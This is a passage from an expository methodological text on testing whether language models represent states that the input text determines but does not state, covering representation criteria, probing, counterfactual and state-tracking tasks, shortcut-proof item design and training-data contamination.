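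This method doesn't work with a language model, because the model's history in a conversation is its input. With fixed weights, the same text produces the same activations, so a tester can't vary the history while keeping the input the same. An event mentioned three pages earlier is still in the input, and so is any intermediate result the model has written out. But the input may lack a statement of the state in question, or a surface feature that reveals it. A list of chess moves, for example, determines where every piece stands without naming most of the squares. For a language model, "unavailable from present input" has to mean that nothing in the text states the answer and that no simple detector could extract it. The tester has to show this for each task before drawing any conclusion from the model's success.

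## Stating a claim about a language model that can be tested

A macaque gets signals from some things and not others, so it is fairly clear which things are absent for it. A language model that handles only text never gets a signal from a monkey, a reef or a chessboard. If a thing is absent whenever it sends no signal itself, everything the model writes about is absent, and even copying a name from the previous sentence is a representation-hungry problem. But the prompt (the text a user gives the model) is available at every step. If mentioning a thing in the prompt makes it present, dragons and next year's elections are present whenever somebody types the words. Neither definition separates the easy problems from the hard ones.

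### Four cases of absence

The relevant factor for a text model is how the prompt and the training data relate to the particular state that an answer depends on. For example, the prompt might be "On Tuesday Ana flew from Perth to Canberra for a meeting at Australia's parliament, and she stayed three nights."

| Case | Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Where did Ana fly from? | Perth | A word in the text |
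| Derivable from the prompt | On which day did her stay end? | Friday | "Tuesday" and "three nights", with the order of the days |
| Known only from training | Which ocean lies off Perth? | The Indian Ocean | The model's weights |
| Contrary to both | If parliament had never left Melbourne, in which state would she have landed? | Victoria | The supposition, with the facts it leaves unchanged |

A device that only copies words from the prompt could find "Perth" but not "Friday", which the prompt doesn't contain. Anyone who can count days can work out "Friday" from the prompt, using the order of the days, which a model learns in training. The answer still counts as derivable because it depends on the prompt. If Ana had stayed four nights, it would be "Saturday". The name of the ocean off Perth is not derivable in this sense, because it doesn't depend on what Ana does.

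The question about Melbourne takes more care to construct. Both the prompt and the training data put parliament in Canberra. The model has to set that aside but keep the facts that the supposition doesn't change, such as which state Melbourne is in. Questions like this easily turn into one of the other kinds. "Which city would she have flown to?" can be answered with a word from the question. A model may have learned an answer to "What if Napoleon had won at Waterloo?" in training, because historians and novelists have written about it at length. A good counterfactual question asks for a consequence that neither the supposition nor the training data states.

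An experimenter can also make a counterfactual comparison without asking the model for one, by running it on the three-night prompt and again on a four-night version. The model just receives two ordinary prompts, and the experimenter compares the results. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for studying whether language models represent options they do not take, distinguishes this kind of manipulation from counterfactual reasoning by the model itself. Anyone who writes up a test should do the same.

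Some philosophers would object that a model trained on text cannot represent Canberra. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the dispute. Sceptics compare such a model to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary in that language, where every word leads only to more words. Others reply that people wrote the training text while dealing with real things, and that a model's "Canberra" may refer to the city because theirs does. A tester doesn't have to settle this, because the claim under test can be that some of the activations stand for the day on which Ana's stay ends according to the text. Ana is made up and no flight took place, but the text still makes Friday the right answer and Saturday a wrong one.

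### Harding's and Yetman's criteria

People who work in machine learning often call any activations between input and output a "representation". In that sense every network represents something at every layer, and there is nothing to test. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. She takes a network performing some task, cuts it at one layer, and asks when the activations there represent a property of the inputs, such as the day on which a stay ends. Her criteria are:

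- information: the activations carry information about the property;
- use: the network uses that information to perform the task;
- misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations,

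$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. Suppose that in a set of prompts the right answer is Friday half the time and Saturday the other half. Then $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If the activations allow a correct guess nine times out of ten, whichever day the guess is, $H(Z \mid h)$ is about 0.47 and the activations carry about 0.53 bits. This quantity belongs to the whole set of prompts. A single list of activations, taken alone, carries no mutual information about anything, because nobody can interpret it without seeing how such lists vary with the property. A probe supplies an interpretation, and Harding counts the information criterion as met when a probe predicts the property well enough on inputs outside its training set.

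To test whether a model uses information about a property, an experimenter reduces that information, leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a model has to continue "the man with the children". Before the change, it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should make the two about equally likely. A shift to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would also change the output, but the model would still be treating the subject as singular.

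The misrepresentation criterion exists because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb can shift the activations towards the values associated with nouns. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, that supports the suspicion. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, there would be no misrepresentation to correct.

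*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. This older view of information rules out error of this kind, but mutual information allows it. In the example with Friday and Saturday, the activations carry half a bit even though they point to the wrong day one time in ten.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a different set of conditions. An inner state represents a feature if all four of these hold:

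1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system is able to exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Yetman leaves open whether they are necessary. Harding is also cautious, calling her criteria building blocks for a theory. The two proposals differ mainly in the range of behaviour a representation should help explain and in how they treat error. Harding ties a representation to one task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to one shopping centre. Yetman's requirement is better for absent states. The woman in the dark hallway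 might avoid her sideboard by following a routine for walking one curve, and a network might likewise have a state that helps it answer one question but not the next. Even a robust strategy fails somewhere, so a tester has to specify in advance the range of questions and wordings over which the state should work.

Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion because whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Someone who reads a correct map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways. In a footnote, Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

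The map examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they are compatible with Harding's criterion, which requires only that a representation could be wrong. In fact, the examples depend on that possibility, because the point of the highway driver example is that most of the map is wrong. Millière and Buckner give the standard reason for keeping the criterion. Flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's nervous system. If nothing makes the state wrong when a bee triggers it, it is simply an accurate detector of flies-or-bees, and calling it a representation adds nothing to a description of its causes. They think the standard for error comes from the state's function, which evolution gives to a frog's states and training may give to a network's.

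In a well-built task about an absent state, the text determines the right answer, so an experimenter can tell when the model is wrong. Suppose the right answer about Ana is "Friday", but the model answers "Saturday". A probe finds Saturday in its activations, and changing only that value to Friday changes the answer to "Friday". The experimenter then has evidence that the model went wrong by misrepresenting the day, which a correct answer couldn't provide. Yetman's conditions don't require experimenters to look for such errors, but they are worth looking for.

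Saying that a model believes something is a stronger claim than saying that it represents it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for belief in states that mark a sentence as true or false. They require these states to be accurate where the model should know the facts, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and to affect what the model writes. Accuracy alone can mislead. In their own work, probes that seemed to separate true from false sentences scored over 80 per cent on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent once the set also contained negated sentences, so the probes had probably found something that only correlated with truth in the original set. These standards don't transfer directly to counterfactual states, because a model that works out that Ana would have landed in Victoria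 should not mark "Ana landed in Victoria" as true. It has to keep the supposition and its consequences consistent with each other but separate from what it treats as fact.

### Recall and representation are not opposites

Yetman contrasts representation-based processing with memorisation and table look-up. A look-up table pairs each possible input with an output, and any function with a finite number of inputs can take this form. Testing a system on a new input can reveal a table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, while a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them can work out the answer.

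Yetman cites as evidence an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired a colour's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code went with a different name but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The new pairs were unlikely to occur in any training data, yet the model did as well as before, at 36 per cent. When they scrambled the pairs at random, accuracy fell to 13 per cent. The model's accuracy on the rotated colours is modest, but stored pairs of codes and names cannot account for it. Millière and Buckner also report that language models memorise some passages word for word but produce other text that is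 not in their training data. They add that a more careful sceptic can accept this and still hold that models do well only on inputs close to what they have seen.

So memorisation and representation-based processing can occur separately. Recall may still involve representation, and Yetman's reply to one objection suggests that it often does. Some critics describe language models as doing approximate retrieval, in which the model returns the answer stored with similar inputs. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that has stored "kitten" by its letter pairs. Given the unfamiliar word "kitty", it finds that most of the letter pairs match and answers *chaton*. Yetman points out that this translator compares its input with stored representations of features, so its retrieval is an example of representation-based processing, not an alternative to it.

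Recalling facts about the world is a clearer case of representing something absent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern of activations in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears in response to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, such as "the coloured bridge in SF". When researchers amplified it, the model brought unrelated conversations round to the bridge. The pattern therefore carries information about the bridge and affects what the model writes, even though the bridge itself is not present. On the paper's account, a model that has learned that Michael Jordan is a basketball player has learned to connect a pattern for Jordan with one for basketball players, not merely that one string of words tends to follow another. When such a model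 answers the question about the ocean off Perth, it is recalling a fact and may well be representing something absent.

Whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out is a separate question from what kind of internal state produced the answer. A model can recall a fact using a state that stands for Perth, or recall a proverb only as a string of words. It can work out Ana's last day using a state that stands for that day, or reach the right answer through a shortcut, such as always counting forward three days because most of the test items happen to have three-night stays.

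A test still has to exclude recall, but for a different reason. If the solution to a chess problem is in the training data, a human player has already looked ahead and worked out the position that would arise. A model that repeats the solution may represent that position well, but its success doesn't show whether it could represent a position that nobody has described. A network can also switch between recall and a general method. Beckmann and Queloz discuss networks that first memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, then much later in training succeed on new ones too, while measures of their internal complexity fall. Finding that a model has memorised some answers in an area doesn't rule out a general method there, or vice versa.

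### Content, processing and guidance

Harding and Yetman both ask whether information is there and whether it does anything. Neither asks how it got there. Sion, who is concerned with future states, divides the matter differently:

- content is internal information about possible later states;
- processing consists of the operations that construct, update or transform this information;
- guidance is the causal contribution the information makes to the final choice.

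In Ana's case, there is content if the activations encode Friday, processing if the network reached Friday by moving forward from Tuesday, and guidance if the encoding of Friday causes the network to answer "Friday". Any of these can occur without the others. A network might store a summary of what usually follows each situation, and so have information about the future when it chooses, without having looked ahead on that occasion. It might also work out where an option leads and then choose by some cruder rule. Processing is the closest of the three to what Clark and Grush meant by running an emulator off-line, and it is the hardest to establish.

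Sion attaches four principles of inference to the division:

1. A correct choice doesn't show which process produced it.
2. If a probe can read a possible future from the activations, it doesn't follow that the network actively constructed that future.
3. Information that a probe can recover need not have contributed to the choice.
4. When a probe fails, the failure counts against that instrument under those conditions, and does not show that the information is absent from the network.

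Yetman illustrates the principle about correct choices with a story. Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, which she has never done from where she is. She comes home with them. She may have used a map of the neighbourhood, in her head or on her phone, but she may also have tried every street in turn, or had a habit of turning right that happens to lead past the school. Her partner can infer very little about how she found the way from her arrival alone. If she had come home without them, she might still have had an excellent map but been blocked by roadworks.

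The principle about failed probes is the easiest to abuse, because someone committed to a hypothesis could use it to explain away any negative result. Sion recognizes this and insists that a negative result must count against a specific hypothesis if the instrument was sensitive enough and there were enough data. In practice, this requires a positive control showing that the same probe can detect something similar that the network is known to encode. Without that control, if the probe finds no representation of Friday, it may simply be unable to detect one.

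### Why activations cannot add information

The word "information" invites a mistake about absent states. It is tempting to say that the network must add the missing state because the text leaves it out. But with fixed weights the activations are a function of the text, and no function of a text can carry more information about a property than the text does. If $x$ is the text,

$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;x).$$

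For a derivable state, the text leaves no uncertainty, so $I(Z;x)$ already equals its maximum, $H(Z)$. The sentence about Ana contains all the information needed to work out the day her stay ends. The weights determine what the network does with that sentence, but they add no facts about Ana.

The network can change the form of the information. In the small network with two binary inputs, the regrouped activations of the middle layer contain no more information about the answer than the inputs do, but a single threshold can now extract the answer. Similarly, a diagram of a chess position contains no more information about the position than the list of moves that led to it, but it shows the position directly. Sion therefore says that the aim is to find out how information becomes "represented, organized, and potentially used", not to find knowledge that the input lacked.

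This makes a probe's result harder to interpret. Suppose "Tuesday" and "three" are readable from the activations, and nothing else relevant is. A powerful enough probe could learn to add the two and report "Friday", even though nothing in the network stood for Friday. High accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of reconstruction, so the experimenter needs to know how well the same answer can be recovered from the text alone, from the model's choice, and from whatever else is readable from the activations. Sion treats these comparisons as part of what the claim means, so to claim that the network represents Friday is to claim that the activations make Friday available in a way these other sources do not explain.

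### Written reasoning as an external stand-in

If a model writes "Tuesday plus three nights is Friday" before it answers, a state that was only derivable is now stated in its input. The model can then answer by copying "Friday".

Clark (2005), in *Beyond the Flesh*, calls such arrangements "surrogate situations": real structures that stand in for some aspect of a situation that is out of reach. His example is a person planning a barn door who lays a small stick on a rough drawing to show where a strut will go. The person is reasoning about a door that doesn't exist yet, but has close contact with the drawing and can look at it, point to it and move the stick. Such cases made Clark find the argument he had made with Toribio less compelling, because he thought it had treated reasoning about something absent as the same thing as reasoning without close contact with anything present.

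The stand-in can change what its user is able to do. Clark cites an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two bowls of fruit, and the bowl a chimpanzee pointed at went to another animal. They could not resist pointing at the larger amount. When the fruit was replaced with numerals they had already learned to understand, they could point at the smaller amount. Clark also notes that people who write their own symbols can put each one down when it is most useful.

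Both points also apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. With enough small written steps, no single inner state has to contain much, and the model and its text together may handle an absent state that the model alone could not. This is a real way of coping with absence, much like Benedetta's use of signs and maps to reach the cathedral in Milan. The model still needs inner states, because something in the network has to produce the word "Friday" the first time. But success with written reasoning is weak evidence for a claim about what the network represents internally. The written reasoning is also not a reliable description of the inner process. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is easy to produce justifications of a model's decisions that don't match how the model works.

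The cleanest way to separate the two is to have the model answer without writing anything first. Sion asks the model to answer with a single letter and records the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced anything. This rules out help from text the model has written, although the network may already have computed its answer by then. A tester using a commercial service must also make sure that the model has not written reasoning that the service hides from the user.

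If the task is too hard for the model without writing out steps, the tester can measure the activations just before the state first appears in the text, and can also edit the text. Suppose the model has written "so her stay ends on Friday", and the tester changes "Friday" to "Saturday" before the model continues. If the final answer becomes Saturday, it depends on the written word. If the answer stays Friday, the model has either kept the day in some other form or worked it out again from the original sentence. Only further measurements of the activations can distinguish between these two explanations.

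The following table lists claims roughly from weakest to strongest. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. The claim that a network uses a state and the claim that it built that state step by step need separate evidence, because a network can use a state that it did not build step by step.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answers correctly about an absent state | Correct answers where the text does not state the answer and simple rules applied to the text fail |
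| It works the answer out from the present text | Correct answers on new or altered items, for which any stored answer would be wrong |
| Its activations carry information about the state before it writes anything | A probe that reads the state on unseen items, from activations at the end of the prompt |
| The network encodes the state, and the probe is not reconstructing it | The probe does better than readers that have only the text, the model's choice, or other quantities readable from the activations |
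| The network uses the encoded state | Changing the encoded state, and as little else as possible, changes the answer as predicted |
| The encoded state stands in for the absent thing | The same state guides answers to several different questions, and wrong values in it account for wrong answers |
| The network constructs the absent state step by step | Intermediate states appear in the predicted order, vary with the demands of the task, and alter the later states when an experimenter changes them |

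## Building tasks whose answer depends on a state the text does not show

To show even that a model answers correctly about an absent state, a tester needs a text that determines the answer without stating it. In tracking tasks, the text describes a series of changes and the model must give the resulting arrangement. In tasks built on counterfactual conditionals, the model must say what would follow if something false were true. A tester can generate any number of either kind from templates and know the right answer to each. It is harder to write items that can't be answered by a simpler method.

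### Boxes and keys

Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, gave ChatGPT a quest with ten boxes and ten keys. At each step an agent opened one box and took one key. After several steps, the model had to list whether each box was open and whether the agent had each key, twenty facts in all. The prompt gave the full list for each of the first two, three or five steps, and the model had to continue from there.

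To keep ChatGPT from relying on familiar wording, Yang and Ettinger sometimes replaced "opened" and "box" with random strings, which were new for each item and explained in the instructions. In other versions they reversed the truth values, so that "False" next to a box meant it was open. Changing the rules like this can also rule out memorised answers.

With plain English and five worked steps, ChatGPT got 95 per cent of the individual facts right but the complete list right only 36 per cent of the time. When "False" meant open, it got 2 per cent of the lists right. Yang and Ettinger took the gap between the scores for facts and lists as a sign that the model could not keep a coherent picture of the situation. But much of the gap arises because a list counts as right only if all twenty facts are right. If a model gets each fact right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent,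 it gets the whole list right with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The score for individual facts also overstates how well the model tracks changes, because each step changes only two facts. A program that copied the last full list would still get about 14 of the 20 right three steps later.

The better evidence came from skipping the early steps and starting from the list those steps would have produced. The complete-list score rose from 22 to 46 per cent with two worked steps, and from 36 to 60 per cent with five. The arrangements were no simpler, so the difficulty must have been the number of steps. Many of the errors were changes to facts that no step had affected, and some of these changes accidentally corrected an earlier wrong answer.

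Failure on this task was more informative than success would have been, because a model could have succeeded by searching the text. Boxes never close again once opened, so a box is open exactly when some step mentions opening it. The experiments also provide no evidence about later models. Yang's 2026 dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reprints them without testing a newer model.

### When the last mention gives the answer

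If objects can move more than once, finding a mention of an object in the text is no longer enough to tell where it ends up. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short stories about somebody tidying a room. For example, she puts a pen into a bag, notices a ring in a box, and moves the ring to a drawer. The question is where one of the objects ends up. People who had 40 seconds to read each story named the right container 87 per cent of the time for the simplest stories and 65 per cent for stories with three objects. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, models with about 70 billion weights, stayed near 100 per cent even with four objects.

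The task requires less tracking than it seems to. Among the eleven free-answer examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the rule "answer with the last container named" is right in six. A slightly better rule, answering with the last container in the last sentence that names the object, is right in all eleven. It works because any later move of the object would have to mention it. The stories never state the whole final arrangement, but they state where each object last went. Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about, which is a good check on whether recent mentions are easier, but it can't rule out this rule, which works whichever object is asked about.

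Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a different kind of shortcut. They used a task by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster in which instructions put objects into seven boxes, remove them or move them. Evidence from the activations suggested that CodeLlama 13B handled "Remove the jar from Box 2" by marking the jar as gone from every box. The original items couldn't reveal this because no object appeared in two boxes at once. So Tang and colleagues wrote three new types of item, 300 of each, and counted how often a model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

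| New item | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The instruction removes it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. The instruction removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The instructions remove the peach from Box 1, then put it into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat items are the weakest of these, since a human reader might assume that the writer had named the wrong box. The pill items don't have this ambiguity. Both models could do well on the original task and still fail them, which is a good reason to write items that test for a specific suspected shortcut rather than only adding more items.

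### Changes that have to be chained

The instruction "Swap the contents of the red and blue boxes" does not identify what is in either box. To work out where a coin is after the swap, a reader must know where it was before, which may depend on earlier swaps going back to the opening description. No later sentence gives the coin's location.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces a test, StateBench, that separates this kind of change from easier ones. Its items are about variables in a program, spreadsheet cells and the like, at four levels of difficulty:

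- a variable keeps its initial value throughout;
- new values overwrite old ones;
- a variable changes by an amount added to its own current value;
- two variables exchange values.

At the two easier levels, the last statement about a variable contains its value, but at the harder levels it may not. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well at the easier levels, but their accuracy on additions and exchanges fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Smaller models with seven billion parameters got about 90 per cent right on overwriting and were at chance on exchanges at every length.

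Long chains are hard because a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises the theory for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer can follow arbitrary rearrangements of five things over texts of unlimited length without writing out intermediate steps. It can if the number of steps it writes out grows in proportion to the length of the text. In practice, written reasoning helps some models much more than others. When ten models used written reasoning on five texts with 1,000 room-swapping events each, three models solved all five texts and five models solved at most one.

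Failure on a very long chain shows little about whether a model can represent an absent state at all. A tester who wants the model to answer without writing out steps should start with chains of a few swaps and add more until accuracy drops.

### A three-box task with numbers

Here is a short item of this kind:

> The coin is in the red box, the key is in the blue box and the ring is in the green box. Mia swaps the contents of the red and blue boxes. Then she swaps the contents of the green and blue boxes. Which box is the coin in?

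The coin goes from red to blue and then from blue to green. The shortcut "answer with the last box mentioned" wrongly gives blue. But someone writing 90 such items by hand will probably want the last swap to move the coin, and will tend to name its destination last. The first draft might look like the third column below.

| What happens to the coin in the last swap | Shortcut | First draft | Balanced set |
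|---|---|---|---|
| It moves to the box named last | Right | 60 | 30 |
| It moves to the box named first | Wrong | 15 | 30 |
| It stays where it is | Wrong | 15 | 30 |
| **Score of the shortcut** | | **67%** | **33%** |

A system that does not track any state would score twice as well as guessing on the first draft of the task set. Balancing the set reduces that system's score to one in three.

Generating every combination is safer than balancing the items by hand. The coin can start in any of three boxes, and each swap can involve any of three pairs, named in either order. That gives six possibilities per swap, so two swaps make $3 \times 6 \times 6 = 108$ items. For any given sequence of swaps, the coin starts in each box once, so it also ends in each box once. Any rule that ignores where the coin started therefore scores exactly one in three, whether it picks the last box, the first box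 or always the red one. Rules that ignore one of the swaps also score one in three. For example, skipping the first swap gives the right answer only when that swap did not move the coin, which is true for one starting box in three.

The total score can still mislead, so the tester should score the items where the last box mentioned is the answer separately from the rest. Suppose a model gets 60 of the 108 items right, or 56 per cent, which is well above chance. It gets all 36 items in the first group right, but only 24 of the other 72. A model would produce this pattern if it named the last box mentioned two times in three and tracked the coin the rest of the time.

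The same items can test a counterfactual state if the tester asks where the coin would be had Mia skipped the first swap. It would have stayed in the red box, because the remaining swap involves only green and blue. In 36 of the 108 items the first swap doesn't touch the coin, so the counterfactual answer is the same as the real one, and the tester should drop these. On the remaining 72, a model that ignores the supposition scores zero. But a model that worked out the real location and then guessed between the other two boxes would score about half, so the chance level needs some care.

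### Counterfactuals that conflict with what the model knows

Nothing in a model's training favours one of Mia's boxes, but training does favour the factual answer when a supposition contradicts a familiar fact. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) tested five older models, GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet, on sentences adapted from experiments with human readers. One begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and goes on to what families would feed their cats. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "cabbages" and "fish". To favour "cabbages", a model has to let the supposition override the association between cats and fish that it learned in training.

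All five models chose "cabbages" more often after the supposition that cats were vegetarians than after a sentence that began "Because cats are carnivores". On the larger, computer-generated set, GPT-3 chose the word that fit the supposition 71 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent after the factual sentence. These results don't establish counterfactual reasoning, because the word "vegetarians" might make "cabbages" more likely wherever it appears. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality", which made "fish" the right answer. A model relying only on the word association would still choose "cabbages".

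A further test checked whether the models could infer the true state from the counterfactual wording alone. It replaced the cats with "the pets", which might eat anything. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so the correct word for what people actually feed them is "fish". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", the correct word is "cabbages". Both clauses contain "vegetarians", so a model that responds only to that word will treat them alike.

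| Model | "Cabbages" after "If cats were vegetarians" | "Cabbages" when "In reality" follows | "Fish" after "If the pets were vegetarians" | "Fish" after "Because the pets are vegetarians" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| BERT | 34% | 39% | 53% | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 57% | 36% | 31% |
| MPNet | 67% | 58% | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-3 | 71% | 28% | 48% | 32% |

If a model understood these sentences, its figures would drop sharply from the first column to the second, and from the third to the fourth. The figures for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet barely changed, so any success they had with the cats came largely from word association. GPT-3 did better but succeeded only partly. Without a supposition, it chose "fish" for the pets 74 per cent of the time. Adding "Because the pets are vegetarians" lowered this by 42 points, but the "if" wording also lowered it by 26, when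 it should not have lowered it at all. On the smaller set of hand-written items, adding "In reality" changed GPT-3's figure by only 13 points.

The cat sentences also show why a tester should score such items in pairs. A model that relies on word association gets every plain counterfactual right and every "In reality" item wrong. A model that always gives the real-world fact does the opposite, so both average 50 per cent. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, both models score zero, and random guessing scores 25 per cent.

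*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests counterfactual reasoning more broadly, with 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, a predecessor of the GPT-6 models in the StateBench tests, scored 65 out of 100. Because these questions have no single right answer, GPT-5.4 graded each explanation on whether it kept to the premise and supported its causal steps. A model can therefore score low because its explanation is incomplete, even if it worked out the counterfactual state. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) is closer to the problem of the vegetarian cats. On 40 cases from policy research, models could use what they knew about causes, but failed when the right answer went against an intuitive one. Neither study repeats Li and colleagues' controlled sentences, so they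 don't show whether current models share the weaknesses of GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Current models could easily be tested on those sentences, although the sentences may now be in their training data.

### Names, answer formats and written steps

Invented names prevent a model from guessing that a letter is in a drawer because letters usually are. They can also make a text harder to read, so a lower score could mean either that the model had been guessing or that the text was harder to follow. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced "postcard" with "pothlard", or described people putting volcanoes and justice into boxes, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. In Yang and Ettinger's test, invented symbols raised the complete-list score from 36 to 52 per cent with five worked steps and lowered it from 34 to 22 per cent with three worked steps. With only 50 items per version, either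 difference could be due to chance.

A fair comparison is harder to build for questions about real people and places. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier studies for comparing invented documents with unrelated factual ones, since the two sets might differ in difficulty. Its real and invented versions use the same templates, so the document's structure and the question's logic stay the same. If a model scores lower on the invented version, it was probably using what it already knew to answer the real one.

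The answer format can hide an ability or create the appearance of one. In Drożdż and Heilbron's test, training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their free-answer scores by up to 52 points. It did not raise their forced-choice scores, and the smallest model's fell from 88.5 to 78 per cent. Before this training, the models could apparently follow the stories but not answer questions about them. Forced choice avoids that problem, but it has a higher chance level, and a model may be able to rule out the wrong options without following the story. In one of the paper's printed examples, someone puts a photo into a bag, and in the wrong continuation she takes it out of a drawer that the story has never mentioned. A model could reject that continuation because it prefers words it has already seen.

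Sometimes a model fails because of the task's format. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes a task with four letters in four numbered boxes and between 2 and 24 swaps. In pilot runs with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost no steps right. The researchers then labelled the positions and had the models restate each swap, so that the scores would measure tracking rather than the ability to handle the format. StateBench includes six formats for the same reason. Small models that scored near 100 per cent on its easiest level in one format were near chance when the same sequences were written as spreadsheet edits.

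The four-box study also runs every problem under several conditions, including one in which the model writes out all the steps and one in which it gives only the answer. Four letters have 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 4 per cent of the time. If a model does well with written steps but falls to 4 per cent without them, it is relying on those steps to keep track of the letters, and its activations at the end of the prompt are a poor place to look for the final arrangement. A model that does well under both conditions is better suited to that search.

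### Checking competence before looking inside

Before examining a model's activations, testers should check that it can do the task without a shortcut. If it can't do the task, a failure to find the absent state in its activations could have many explanations. If it uses a shortcut, testers may think they have found the absent state when they have only found the shortcut. On the unbalanced first draft of the three-box task, a probe that only read the last box mentioned would give the coin's correct location 67 per cent of the time.

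A check for the three-box task might start with items that have no swaps, which test only whether the model understands the question and the format, and then add items with one swap and with two. On the 108 two-swap items, guessing gives 36 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{108 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 4.9$, so a model with fewer than about 46 right answers may well be guessing. Beating chance is not enough, as the model with 60 right answers showed. A stricter rule would require, say, 90 per cent accuracy both on the items where the last box mentioned is right and, separately, on those where it is wrong. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

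When a model falls short, the pattern of errors usually points to the reason.

| Failure | How it shows in the three-box results |
|---|---|
| The model can't handle the format | It makes errors even with no swaps, and does much better when it only has to choose between options |
| It answers with the last box mentioned | It is nearly always right where that box is the answer and mostly wrong elsewhere |
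| It loses track over several changes | Accuracy falls with each added swap, and recovers if the text starts from a later arrangement |
| It goes by where things usually belong | Accuracy falls when odd or invented objects replace familiar ones in the same sentences |
| It ignores the supposition | Its answers to counterfactual questions match the real arrangement |
| It mixes up supposition and fact | Its answers about the real arrangement change when a supposition comes first |
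| It depends on written steps | It does well with them and scores about one in three without them |

A perfect score isn't ideal either, because the tester will later need some wrong answers to check whether they occur when a value inside the model is wrong. The most useful number of swaps is one at which the model usually names the right box without relying on a shortcut, but sometimes names the wrong one.

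## Ruling out answers recalled from training data

A model that names the right box may have worked out where the coin is, or it may be recalling the answer from its training data. Researchers call the presence of test items or their answers in the training data contamination. Recall can involve representing something absent, but a tester has to rule out recall before claiming that a model worked out an answer. The weakest methods look for signs that an item was in the training data. Stronger ones change the item so that a stored answer would be wrong, and the strongest uses a question whose answer nobody knew when training ended.

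### Searching the training data

Some developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for a test item. Finding the item with its answer shows that the model could have recalled the answer, though not that it did. Finding nothing is some evidence against recall, but a simple search matches strings of words and can miss a reworded copy.

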